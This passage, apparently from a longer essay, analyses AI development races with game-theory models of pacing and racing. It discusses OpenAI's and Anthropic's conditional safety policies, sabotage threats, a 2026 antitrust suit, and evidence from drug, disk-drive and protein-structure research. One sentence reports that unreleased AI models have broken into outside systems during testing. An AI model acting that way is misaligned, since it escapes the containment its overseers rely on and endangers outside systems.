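Speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a year of racing adds one unit of capability. A *safety threshold*, which represents progress in alignment research and in public institutions, rises at a constant speed that neither developer controls. A disaster that ends both developers' profits can happen whenever either one's capability is above the threshold, but not otherwise. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up, whereas in the first model the danger ended as soon as both developers stopped.

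Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under *racing*, both developers always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, developers that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it or keep racing. The threat in pacing is that a developer that breaks away gets either a temporary lead or a race.

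Suppose a year of racing raises a developer's own profit at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. The discount rate is 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is a constant h. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 a year. In years of current profit, joint pacing is worth

1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but they run the risk of disaster. Joint racing is worth

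1/(0.3 − 0.2 + h) = 1/(0.1 + h).

The two values are equal when h is 0.1. At 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and racing is worth 4, so both developers would prefer to pace. But each developer controls only its own speed. The table shows what it earns at a hazard of 0.12 if its rival's behaviour never changes.

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Developer races | 5.9 | 4.5 |

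Racing gives a developer a higher payoff whether its rival races or waits. Two developers that ignored each other would therefore both race and get 4.5 each, although they could each have got 5 if both had waited.

If the rival threatens to race as soon as it sees the developer speed up, breaking away is worth 4.5 to the developer instead of 5.9, and the developer does better to keep pacing. The rival has good reason to carry out the threat, since it would earn only 2.7 if it kept pacing while the developer raced. So pacing can be an equilibrium at this hazard, but only because each developer watches the other and would race if the other did.

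The model has three regions of risk. With these numbers, they are:

- Below a hazard of 0.1, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, so the developers cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- From 0.1 to 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The threat to race fails in the third region because the leader would no longer carry it out. Suppose a leader at the threshold has a lead worth half a year of racing over a rival that never slows down. The leader can pace for a year, until the rival catches up, and then race. At a hazard of 0.12, pacing first is worth about 4.4, slightly less than the 4.5 from racing immediately. At 0.2, pacing first is worth 3.5, compared with 3.3 from racing immediately, so the leader slows down even though it expects no restraint in return.

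In the middle region, which includes 0.15 itself, the developers may both keep racing, because neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. Comparing 5 with 4 shows how much they would gain by pacing together, but not whether they will do so.

The developers in these examples start at the threshold. Developers who start above it remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.12, two level developers would pause only if they had raced for less than about three months beyond the threshold. At a hazard of 0.2, the limit is nearly ten months. A threat to resume racing is therefore most useful early, before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

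Faster safety progress helps in this model because developers that pace can then advance faster too. If safety moved at 0.7 of full speed instead of 0.5, the boundaries between the regions would drop from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.06 and 0.09. But safety work that only lowered the hazard above the threshold could undermine pacing. Cutting that hazard from 0.12 to 0.08, with safety still moving at half speed, would make permanent pacing impossible. Stafford and colleagues found a similar problem when safer technology encouraged states to deploy it sooner.

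### Racing behind closed doors

A developer can't respond to progress it doesn't see. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building an AI model and deploying it. The AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment. A developer that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, and a rival that starts racing afterwards can't erase that lead.

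| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Pacing cannot hold |
| 0.11 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 years |
| 0.12 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 years |
| 0.14 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 years |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Any length |

AI developers usually release models within months of training them, so these limits look generous. But the limits depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. Suppose a year of racing raised a developer's own profit at a rate of 60% and lowered its rival's at a rate of 40%. Joint pacing and joint racing would be worth the same as before, but a secret lead would be worth far more. At a hazard of 0.12, the longest tolerable lag would fall from 2.4 years to six months.

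Unreleased AI models have already broken into outside systems during testing, so the assumption that only deployed models are dangerous fits AI poorly. If secret racing were dangerous from the first day, it would be somewhat less attractive than in the table. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the developers' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Developers that cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

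### What companies have promised

A developer using the pacing strategy in effect tells a rival, "We will hold back while you do, and speed up if you don't." OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that depend on what their rivals do, but neither policy includes that offer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. Lower requirements could let OpenAI release a model sooner.

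OpenAI attached four conditions. It would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, withholding OpenAI's version may prevent little harm. Through the clause, OpenAI also warns rivals that they may not keep the customers they win by cutting safeguards. And a company that states its conditions in advance is easier to hold accountable than one that quietly lowers its standards.

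As a threat, however, the clause is slow and vague. The checks that make it more responsible also weaken it as a deterrent, because they give a rival more time to profit before OpenAI responds. Suppose a rival earns an extra $100 million for each month it is on the market while OpenAI waits, and releasing without safeguards costs it $150 million in fines and lost trust. The rival loses $50 million by cutting safeguards if OpenAI responds after one month, but gains $50 million if OpenAI takes two months to confirm what happened.

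If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, one company's careless release could also lower everyone else's requirements. OpenAI's post doesn't explain when the company would raise its own again, and OpenAI judges whether it has met the clause's conditions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the wider framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The 2025 wording may not last, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

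In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. A newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026) describes the policy as "public but non-binding" and explains that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying dangerous work if it lacked "a significant lead over a competitor". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic would still keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead.

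Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its original promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, which "hasn't materialized as of yet". He also thought Anthropic would lose its "credibility to talk about risks" if it stopped training frontier models while its rivals carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy, gave as another reason that the old commitments had pressured staff to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, because a high assessment could force the company to stop.

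The second model partly supports Anthropic. An unconditional promise to pace gives a rival no reason to hold back. At a hazard of 0.12, a rival that races against a developer keeping this promise earns 5.9, while the developer earns 2.7. The promise also doesn't reduce the danger when the two are equally advanced, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced developer.

In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer that slows down alone does reduce the danger. Whether a lone pause helps in practice depends on which model is more accurate. Gan's seems more accurate for accidents during training and testing, since each laboratory does its own training and testing. If the danger is misuse of a capability that criminals could get from either company, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit better.

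Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objects that Anthropic has abandoned the clear principle that a company should not build what it can't confidently make safe. Anthropic repeatedly writes in its new policy that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thinks "will not" would be more accurate. He is right that Anthropic chose not to commit, although it may have good reasons.

Another weakness is that the remaining promise applies when it is easiest to keep, since a developer with a large lead can wait without much fear that a rival will move first. When rivals are level and the pressure to rush is greatest, the policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause. The policy does give a rival some reason to slow down, because Anthropic's lead would then grow until Anthropic had to slow down too. But the rival would have to fall substantially behind first, and then trust Anthropic to admit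 how far ahead it was. A promise to match a rival's restraint while the two were level would be much closer to the pacing strategy.

### Keeping the laggard's threat alive

A leader might instead pay a laggard to stay out of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why this can fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

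They suggest that the leader share technology instead. The laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. These discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word, so the leader has a lasting reason to honor the deal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, in which countries that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

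In Stafford and Trager's model, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. They find that a deal to avoid racing can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. For AI, the leader would need to find discoveries to share that are valuable to the laggard but don't speed up the research the laggard has agreed to give up. This may be difficult because the same chips and training methods serve many purposes.

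### Threatening to sabotage the project

If a small lead could bring military dominance, a state that carries out its threat to resume racing might do so too late. Amodei wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be "limited enough that defection would not be militarily existential", as quoted in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. A state that fears a rival's lead may prefer to threaten the rival's project.

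*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites one such proposal, the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They outline how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

A threat to sabotage a rival's project is credible only if the state making it would do better to carry it out than not. Suppose that state B loses 50 if state A finishes first, and that A's retaliation for sabotage would cause B a loss of 20. An attack with a 60% chance of stopping A's project would prevent an average loss of 30, which is more than 20, so the threat is credible. If A spreads its computing over many sites and the chance falls to 30%, the attack would prevent an average loss of only 15, and B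 would do better not to attack. The harm from retaliation is also very hard to estimate. A state that feared that its attack might lead to nuclear war would need to be extremely worried about its rival's project before it struck.

For the threat to work, State A must also know which activities would provoke an attack and believe that B won't attack if A avoids them. But there is no obvious boundary between training runs for ordinary research and those meant to gain dominance. If B can't tell them apart, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

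A credible threat of sabotage can delay a launch. Unlike a shared catastrophe, which harms leader and follower alike, sabotage mainly harms the developer that launches first, so it makes leading less attractive relative to following. In the earlier launch-date example, the first of two rivals launched after 0.81 years. If launching first also brought an expected loss of $30 million from sabotage, regardless of the date, the first launch would come after 1.75 years.

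This delay disappears if the threat starts too late. If B could not attack until the end of the first year, A could still launch at 0.81 years. A developer that had planned to launch later might move its launch forward to avoid the attack. B also has a deadline, because sabotage is useful only before A finishes. If B can't see how close A is, it may attack early to be safe. A could respond by hiding its computing, which would lengthen the detection lag and also make ordinary restraint harder. So sabotage can delay a project that both sides can see, but a race to hide or protect data centres could undo much of the benefit.

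### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies can't lawfully sabotage one another, so they have to rely on threats to compete, which creates a different legal problem. Economists use the same kind of threat to explain how companies keep prices high. Each avoids cutting prices because it expects the others to start a price war if it does. In the AI model, the companies slow progress instead of keeping prices high.

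On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei called for slower progress and the heads of the other three AI businesses publicly agreed.

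According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

American antitrust law generally draws the same distinction. Competitors may not agree to restrict competition, but a company may usually watch its rivals and adjust its own conduct. In theory, the pacing strategy needs no agreement, since each developer only responds to what it sees. But in the middle region of risk, the developers also have to expect each other to pace, and the easiest way to create that expectation is to talk. The plaintiffs cite a July 2026 statement in which senior AI employees acknowledged "intense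 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the employees were asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, so the statement is weak evidence of a private deal.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Sam Altman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, thought OpenAI could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That procedural ruling did not settle whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make companies more cautious about telling one another when they would slow down or speed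 up, which would make pacing harder to start.

Smaller companies worry that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told WKAR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies with the most computing power, money and customers.

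Bellamy's objection is strong against a freeze that applies to everyone but weaker against Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which only the leader slows down and the follower may race until it catches up. If the frontier moved at half speed, a developer six months behind would catch up within a year by continuing at full speed. Frosst's objection applies to both, because a slower frontier would not give Cohere more chips, and the leaders could use their spare chips to win customers.

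In the pacing strategy, the leader gives up its lead so that its rival will then slow down with it. American companies might accept that exchange with each other, but it is harder to accept when the follower is Chinese. Tom's Hardware notes that Amodei's essay called for widening the American lead, and quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which described his proposed agreement as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". A plan to preserve the lead over China gives Chinese developers much less reason to wait.

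## Do companies spend more when a rival is close?

In the models where companies invest in steps, rivals spend most when they are level. A laggard spends less or drops out, and a leader far ahead slows to the pace it would choose alone. Economists have looked for this pattern among makers of medicines and disk drives, and in laboratory games where volunteers compete for a prize.

Rivalry's effect on spending is hard to detect because competing companies often have the same reasons to spend. Suppose two drug companies each spend $10 million a year on research into a disease. University scientists then discover a protein that seems to cause it, and both companies raise their budgets to $20 million. Each might have done the same if the other hadn't existed.

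A real race can produce the same pattern. When one company falls behind, both should spend less, and when it catches up, both should spend more. Budgets that rise and fall together are therefore weak evidence of a race, while budgets that move independently are a problem for the theory. Some events do separate the two explanations:

| Event | If the companies are racing | If they only share an opportunity |
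|---|---|---|
| A discovery makes the field more promising | Both spend more | Both spend more |
| One company catches up with the other | Both spend more | Neither responds to the other |
| One company drops out for reasons of its own | The other continues, but more slowly | The other continues as before |

### Budgets in drug discovery

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) studied the search for promising new drugs, which comes before clinical trials. It used internal records from 10 major pharmaceutical companies, covering more than 17 years. The records gave spending and results for each research programme. This detail matters because a company may be ahead in one disease and behind in another, which its total research budget would not show.

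The link between a company's spending on a programme and its rivals' spending was very weak, and it disappeared after accounting for how promising each field was. Changes in a company's spending were also unrelated to the corresponding figures for its rivals, as was "news", meaning spending that differed from what would have been expected.

Cockburn and Henderson found no link between rival drug companies' spending that remained after they allowed for scientific opportunity. This is evidence against a simple race in which companies respond in kind to each other's budgets. It is weaker evidence against models in which only close rivals respond to each other, because an average over all programmes could hide a few intense contests among many uneven ones.

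A company's spending on a programme depended heavily on what it had spent before. Cockburn and Henderson think this was partly because changing a research budget is costly. To respond to a rival, a drug company might first need to hire chemists and equip a laboratory. An AI developer can move chips between projects much faster than that, so it could respond in weeks even if drug companies did not.

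Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies' own research was more productive when their rivals' research went well, which they interpret as evidence that the companies learned from one another. In a winner-take-all race, one company's discovery should leave less for the others to find. Some of the pattern could also come from fields where the state of the science made discoveries easier for everyone, but that wouldn't support the winner-take-all theory either.

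They don't claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour, since game theory is consistent with many patterns of spending, including this one. They conclude only that the most extreme models, in which rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, probably describe the drug industry poorly. That seems right, and it matters for the launch example, which is also extreme because the two developers, with no second prize, wasted everything they could have gained.

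### Disk-drive makers that were behind

Cockburn and Henderson tested whether rivals' budgets moved together. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) asked how a company's position affected what it did next. He studied the computer disk drive industry, which he considered particularly suitable for detecting races.

Lerner found that companies that trailed the leader innovated more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if laggards tended to give up. The result also fits poorly with Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader works harder than the follower.

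A shared opportunity is a less likely explanation here than in a comparison of budgets, because a general advance in disk technology would help leaders and followers alike. Lerner also controlled for technological opportunity, companies' difficulty raising money, and companies entering and leaving the industry. Lerner reports that the pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use, and where there were many entrants. In both cases a company has less reason to watch one particular rival, so this is some evidence that the companies were reacting to each other.

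But Lerner measured innovation rather than effort, which is what the models predict. A follower that can study the leader's product may improve its own quickly without working harder. His finding is therefore better evidence that followers stayed active than that they outspent the leader.

Lerner connects the pattern with Jennifer Reinganum's explanation of why an established company might innovate less than a challenger. A new product partly replaces sales of the old one, and the leader has more of those sales to lose.

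Suppose the leader earns $60 million a year from its current drive and a follower earns $10 million. Whichever launches the next generation will earn $100 million a year in total. The leader would gain $40 million by launching it and the follower $90 million, so the follower has more reason to hurry. But if the leader expects the follower to launch soon and cut its profit to $20 million, the leader would gain $80 million by launching first. The threat from the follower doubles the leader's incentive, although the follower's is still larger.

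Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated the size of these effects from data on disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. He found that established companies had strong reasons to preempt their rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than new entrants. But they were reluctant to innovate because new products would take sales from their old ones, and this reluctance explained at least 51% of the gap between when entrants and established companies innovated. The estimate depends on how well a model fitted to the industry's history describes the companies' choices, but it suggests that a leader can move late even when it is worried about rivals.

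However, *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers the same industry from 1977 to 1997, found support for a model in which leaders tend to keep their position once a generation of drives is mature. Small companies sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation or improve one that is still young, but license their improvements to mature generations. This is consistent with Lerner's result if followers make most of their gains when the technology changes. On this view, an AI developer that is behind would have the most reason to continue when it expects a new training method to replace the current one.

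Lerner's result doesn't refute every race model either. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) describes a race in which companies' past research continues to help them, and finds that under some conditions the company that is behind works to catch up. Race theory can therefore explain both laggards that give up and laggards that try harder. A proper test would have to measure the conditions that determine which happens, such as how much a follower's past research still helps it and how much a company earns by finishing second.

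### When a rival's drug fails

The cleanest field evidence comes from rivals' failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied what drug companies did with their own projects after a competitor abandoned one. The evidence is clean because rivals can't choose when a trial result arrives, and because drug companies disclose much more about their projects than companies in most industries do. They register their trials publicly and usually reveal when they stop developing a drug.

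Krieger followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. When a competitor's drug failed, he recorded whether it was for the same disease and whether it acted on the same biological target in the same way. This let him separate two effects of a failure. Losing a competitor makes a market more attractive, but learning that a similar drug doesn't work makes a company's own drug look less promising.

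| Failed rival drug | What the company learns | Change in the rate at which it ended its own project |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | It has one competitor fewer, but its own approach may not work | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Its own approach may not work | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | It has one competitor fewer | No significant change |

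The changes apply to the six months after the news. Companies ended an average of 1.2% of surviving projects each quarter, so a 109% increase would raise that to about 2.5%.

In spring 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition. If these companies had cared only about winning the market, they should have welcomed Incyte's failure.

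Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time, which would look like one company reacting to the other. Several checks by Krieger make this explanation unlikely. Companies did not end projects at an unusual rate in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The response was also much the same among projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial, which typically takes about two and a half years. Companies with trials still running had much less bad news of their own to act on.

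The last row of the table is the best test of rivalry, since a company learns little about its own drug when one with a different mechanism fails. If rivals matter, losing one should make a company more likely to continue developing its drug. On average, it made no difference. But losing one competitor was routine in most of these markets. Companies saw at least one such failure in 95% of the projects, and in 54% of the observations one had occurred within the previous six months.

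After a rival drug with a different mechanism failed, companies did become more likely to continue their own projects in diseases with fewer competing projects, and also in diseases with fewer approved drugs. So competition for the market influenced their decisions, but mainly when there were few competitors. There are only a few leading AI developers, so drug projects with few competitors are a better comparison for them than the average drug project.

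Race models also predict that the surviving company will slow down. Krieger's data can't test this because he measured whether companies continued, not how fast they worked or what they spent. He found that companies reacted similarly to a rival's failure whether they had entered phase II before the rival, after it or within a year of it. Projects that had entered first responded most to news about their own mechanism, so these leaders did not ignore a follower's bad results. Companies with drugs already in phase III, however, did not react noticeably to phase II failures, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

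Krieger also found that companies were 24% more likely to end a drug project at any given time if the drug had more than the median number of competitors using the same mechanism. Krieger's explanation is that companies were more willing to start doubtful projects when they expected to learn from rivals' trials. In Hoppe's model, the chance to learn from others makes a company wait. Drug companies can't easily wait because their patents are running out, so they start together and stop when bad results come in. If AI developers did the same with a risky training method, several might be using it before anyone discovered the problem.

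Learning from rivals had a modest effect overall. Companies ended 2,550 of the projects during the study, and Krieger estimates that they would have ended 129 fewer if they had started the same projects but not learned from rivals. AI developers would probably react to rivals' failures less often, since they rarely announce that a training run has failed.

### Races with volunteers

An experimenter can remove the problem of shared opportunity by fixing the prize, the cost of effort and the distance to the finish. If players then work harder when a rival draws level, the reason can't be a scientific discovery.

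*Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model and found that players mostly departed from it. Leaders invested no more than followers, except when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap as the model predicts, and followers did not almost stop investing when the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, which fits the model. But players generally invested more as they progressed, wherever their rival was, so they may have been responding to the approaching finish rather than to a close rival. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

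A single patent race may be a poor model of an industry where companies compete for one product after another. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) ran experimental races with several prizes and no fixed end, which is closer to how AI developers compete. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader while total research falls. The players responded far less to such changes, and in most versions of the game one player tended to become entrenched whatever the theory predicted.

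In the 2008 working-paper version, Breitmoser and colleagues reported that investment was highest when rivals were close, as the race models predict. But small changes to the rules affected the players less than predicted.

Standard theory assumes that players never make mistakes. *Quantal response equilibrium*, a modified version that allows for mistakes, much more closely matched what Breitmoser and colleagues observed. It assumes that players usually choose the better option, but often choose a slightly worse one and rarely a disastrous one.

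A more recent experiment gives the race models their best support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races in randomly matched pairs. Each player needed 16 points to win a prize of 20. In each round, a player could invest nothing, 0.2 for one point, or 0.8 for two points. If both players invested, each received an extra point, to represent learning from the rival. Players could see each other's progress and past choices. They shared the prize if they finished in the same round with equal points.

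The theory predicts that level players in this game will both invest two points every round. If one player is at least two points ahead, it should invest one point and the other should quit. A race that starts level at zero should last six rounds and cost the pair 9.6. A two-point head start should make the race slower and cheaper, with 14 rounds and a total cost of 2.8.

| Position at the start of a round | Predicted investment | Average in long races | Average in short races |
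|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if at least two points ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if at least two points behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The averages also include rounds in which the gap was a single point. Under the theory, leaders may invest two in those rounds and followers may keep trying, so some effort by followers is consistent with it. Level players invested the most and followers the least, as the theory predicts. If followers had invested as much as level players, the experiment would have been strong evidence against the theory.

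Followers did not give up as readily as they should have. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so those who started behind had little to gain by continuing. But a one-point investment cost only five cents and the prize was worth five Canadian dollars, so a player might have carried on just to stay in the game. The same mistake would cost an AI developer billions of dollars, which should discourage it, unless its managers also cared about prestige or being at the frontier.

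The players moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience. In sessions that began with long races, followers' average investment fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second. In sessions that began with short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. AI developers have trained far fewer frontier models than these volunteers played rounds, so they have had less chance to learn when to stop.

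The theory also predicts that all 94 races with a level start should end in a tie, but only 50 of all 470 races had two winners. Once one player got ahead, the race could become the slower and cheaper kind.

Kassab and Xie found that players invested more after a round in which they had received the extra point for learning. They think learning from the rival gave players an incentive to invest. However, players could only get the point by investing, so the pattern may partly reflect a tendency for players who were already investing to continue, much as drug companies tended to keep spending what they had spent before.

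Kassab and Xie describe two earlier experiments. Aghion and colleagues found in 2018 that stronger competition between products led players who were level to invest more in research and those who were behind to invest less, which supports the claim that the effect of rivalry depends on the gap between rivals. In a 2005 experiment by Silipo, players could choose their research investment jointly or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI developers behaved the same way, close rivals would find it easiest to agree on a slower pace while the prize was still distant, and the agreement would be most likely to fail when one more training run might win the prize.

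## Do competitors really move too early?

The preemption models predict that rivals act before they are ready. This is a stronger claim than saying that a company spends more when a rival is close, since it may do that without finishing anything too soon. Testing the prediction requires records of how long each project took and how good the result was. Few industries keep such records, but structural biologists do. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second.

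The theory comes from *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), which models researchers who each make a breakthrough in private and decide how long to develop it before publishing. More time improves the work, but a rival with the same idea may publish first. In the model, when researchers differ in ability, those who make discoveries faster also spend longer developing them. This resembles the launch example, where a developer with a more distant rival could wait longer.

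In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) add that scientists choose which projects to enter. Important problems attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush those problems the most and solve them the least well.

### Dating and scoring a protein structure

Most journals require scientists to deposit their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. Each entry includes the date the team collected X-ray data from a crystal of the protein and the date it deposited the finished structure, usually around the time it submitted a paper. Hill and Stein treat the interval between these dates as the time spent on the project. This leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest step, so they are more cautious about their results on time than about those on quality.

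The archive's software calculates or checks the quality scores, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three scores into one index:

- *Resolution* is the finest detail in the X-ray data. At the best resolutions scientists can tell individual atoms apart, and at the worst they can see only the general arrangement of the chain.
- *R-free* measures how badly the proposed structure fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it.
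- *Ramachandran outliers* are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unrealistic angle, which usually means that the scientist has made an error.

Hill and Stein used each protein's potential as a stand-in for how worried scientists were about rivals, which no archive records. A protein's potential is how often other scientists would be expected to cite a paper on its structure. They estimated it using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. These facts explained about 18% of the variation in how structures ranked by citations. Hill and Stein also recorded a race whenever a second team had deposited the same structure by the time the first team's became public.

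They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. High-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop that size moves an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

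### Scientists with less reason to race

Important proteins might be harder to solve. Controlling for their size and weight reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth. When Hill and Stein compared proteins solved under the same lead scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

A better check uses the structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to worry about being first. If important proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for these groups too.

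| Change from a low-potential protein to a high-potential one | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column gives Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first. For the least important proteins, the two kinds of team did work of about the same quality.

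The structural-genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, mainly because they rarely wrote a paper before depositing a structure. They had more people working on each one, too. A short project is therefore not always rushed, and the number of weeks an AI developer spends on safety work is an imperfect measure of how careful it is.

One result fits the theory less well. Projects that actually ended in a race took about five months less than others of similar complexity, but the quality of their structures was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein explain that actual races are a poor guide to how much competition scientists feared, since a scientist may worry about a rival who doesn't exist or fail to notice one who does. They therefore also compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. The extra competition was associated with projects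 about two months shorter and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This comparison assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition, which is hard to prove.

Hill and Stein varied the fear of rivals directly in a survey experiment. They told some structural biologists that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that this was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. The expected rival reduced an index of six quality checks, such as repeating the main experiments, by only 3.4%. Some of the time saved may come from working harder rather than skipping checks, although scientists may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip them. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists completed the survey. In a larger version covering other fields, from ecology to optics, an expected rival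 also shortened projects in every field.

Taken together, this is good evidence that fear of a rival makes scientists finish sooner and do worse work. The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed.

### Can someone else repair rushed work?

Scientists who publish early may not be publishing too early, since others can use a result as soon as it appears. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who published a survey of proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

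A poor protein structure is harder to improve, because the next team usually has to grow new crystals and start again. Later teams eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement came after 3.1 years on average, and the best version after 4.1 years. Assuming a cost of about $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Allowing for a higher or lower cost per structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figures count every repeated structure as a result of racing. Some teams would surely have repeated the work anyway as their equipment improved, so the lower figures seem more believable.

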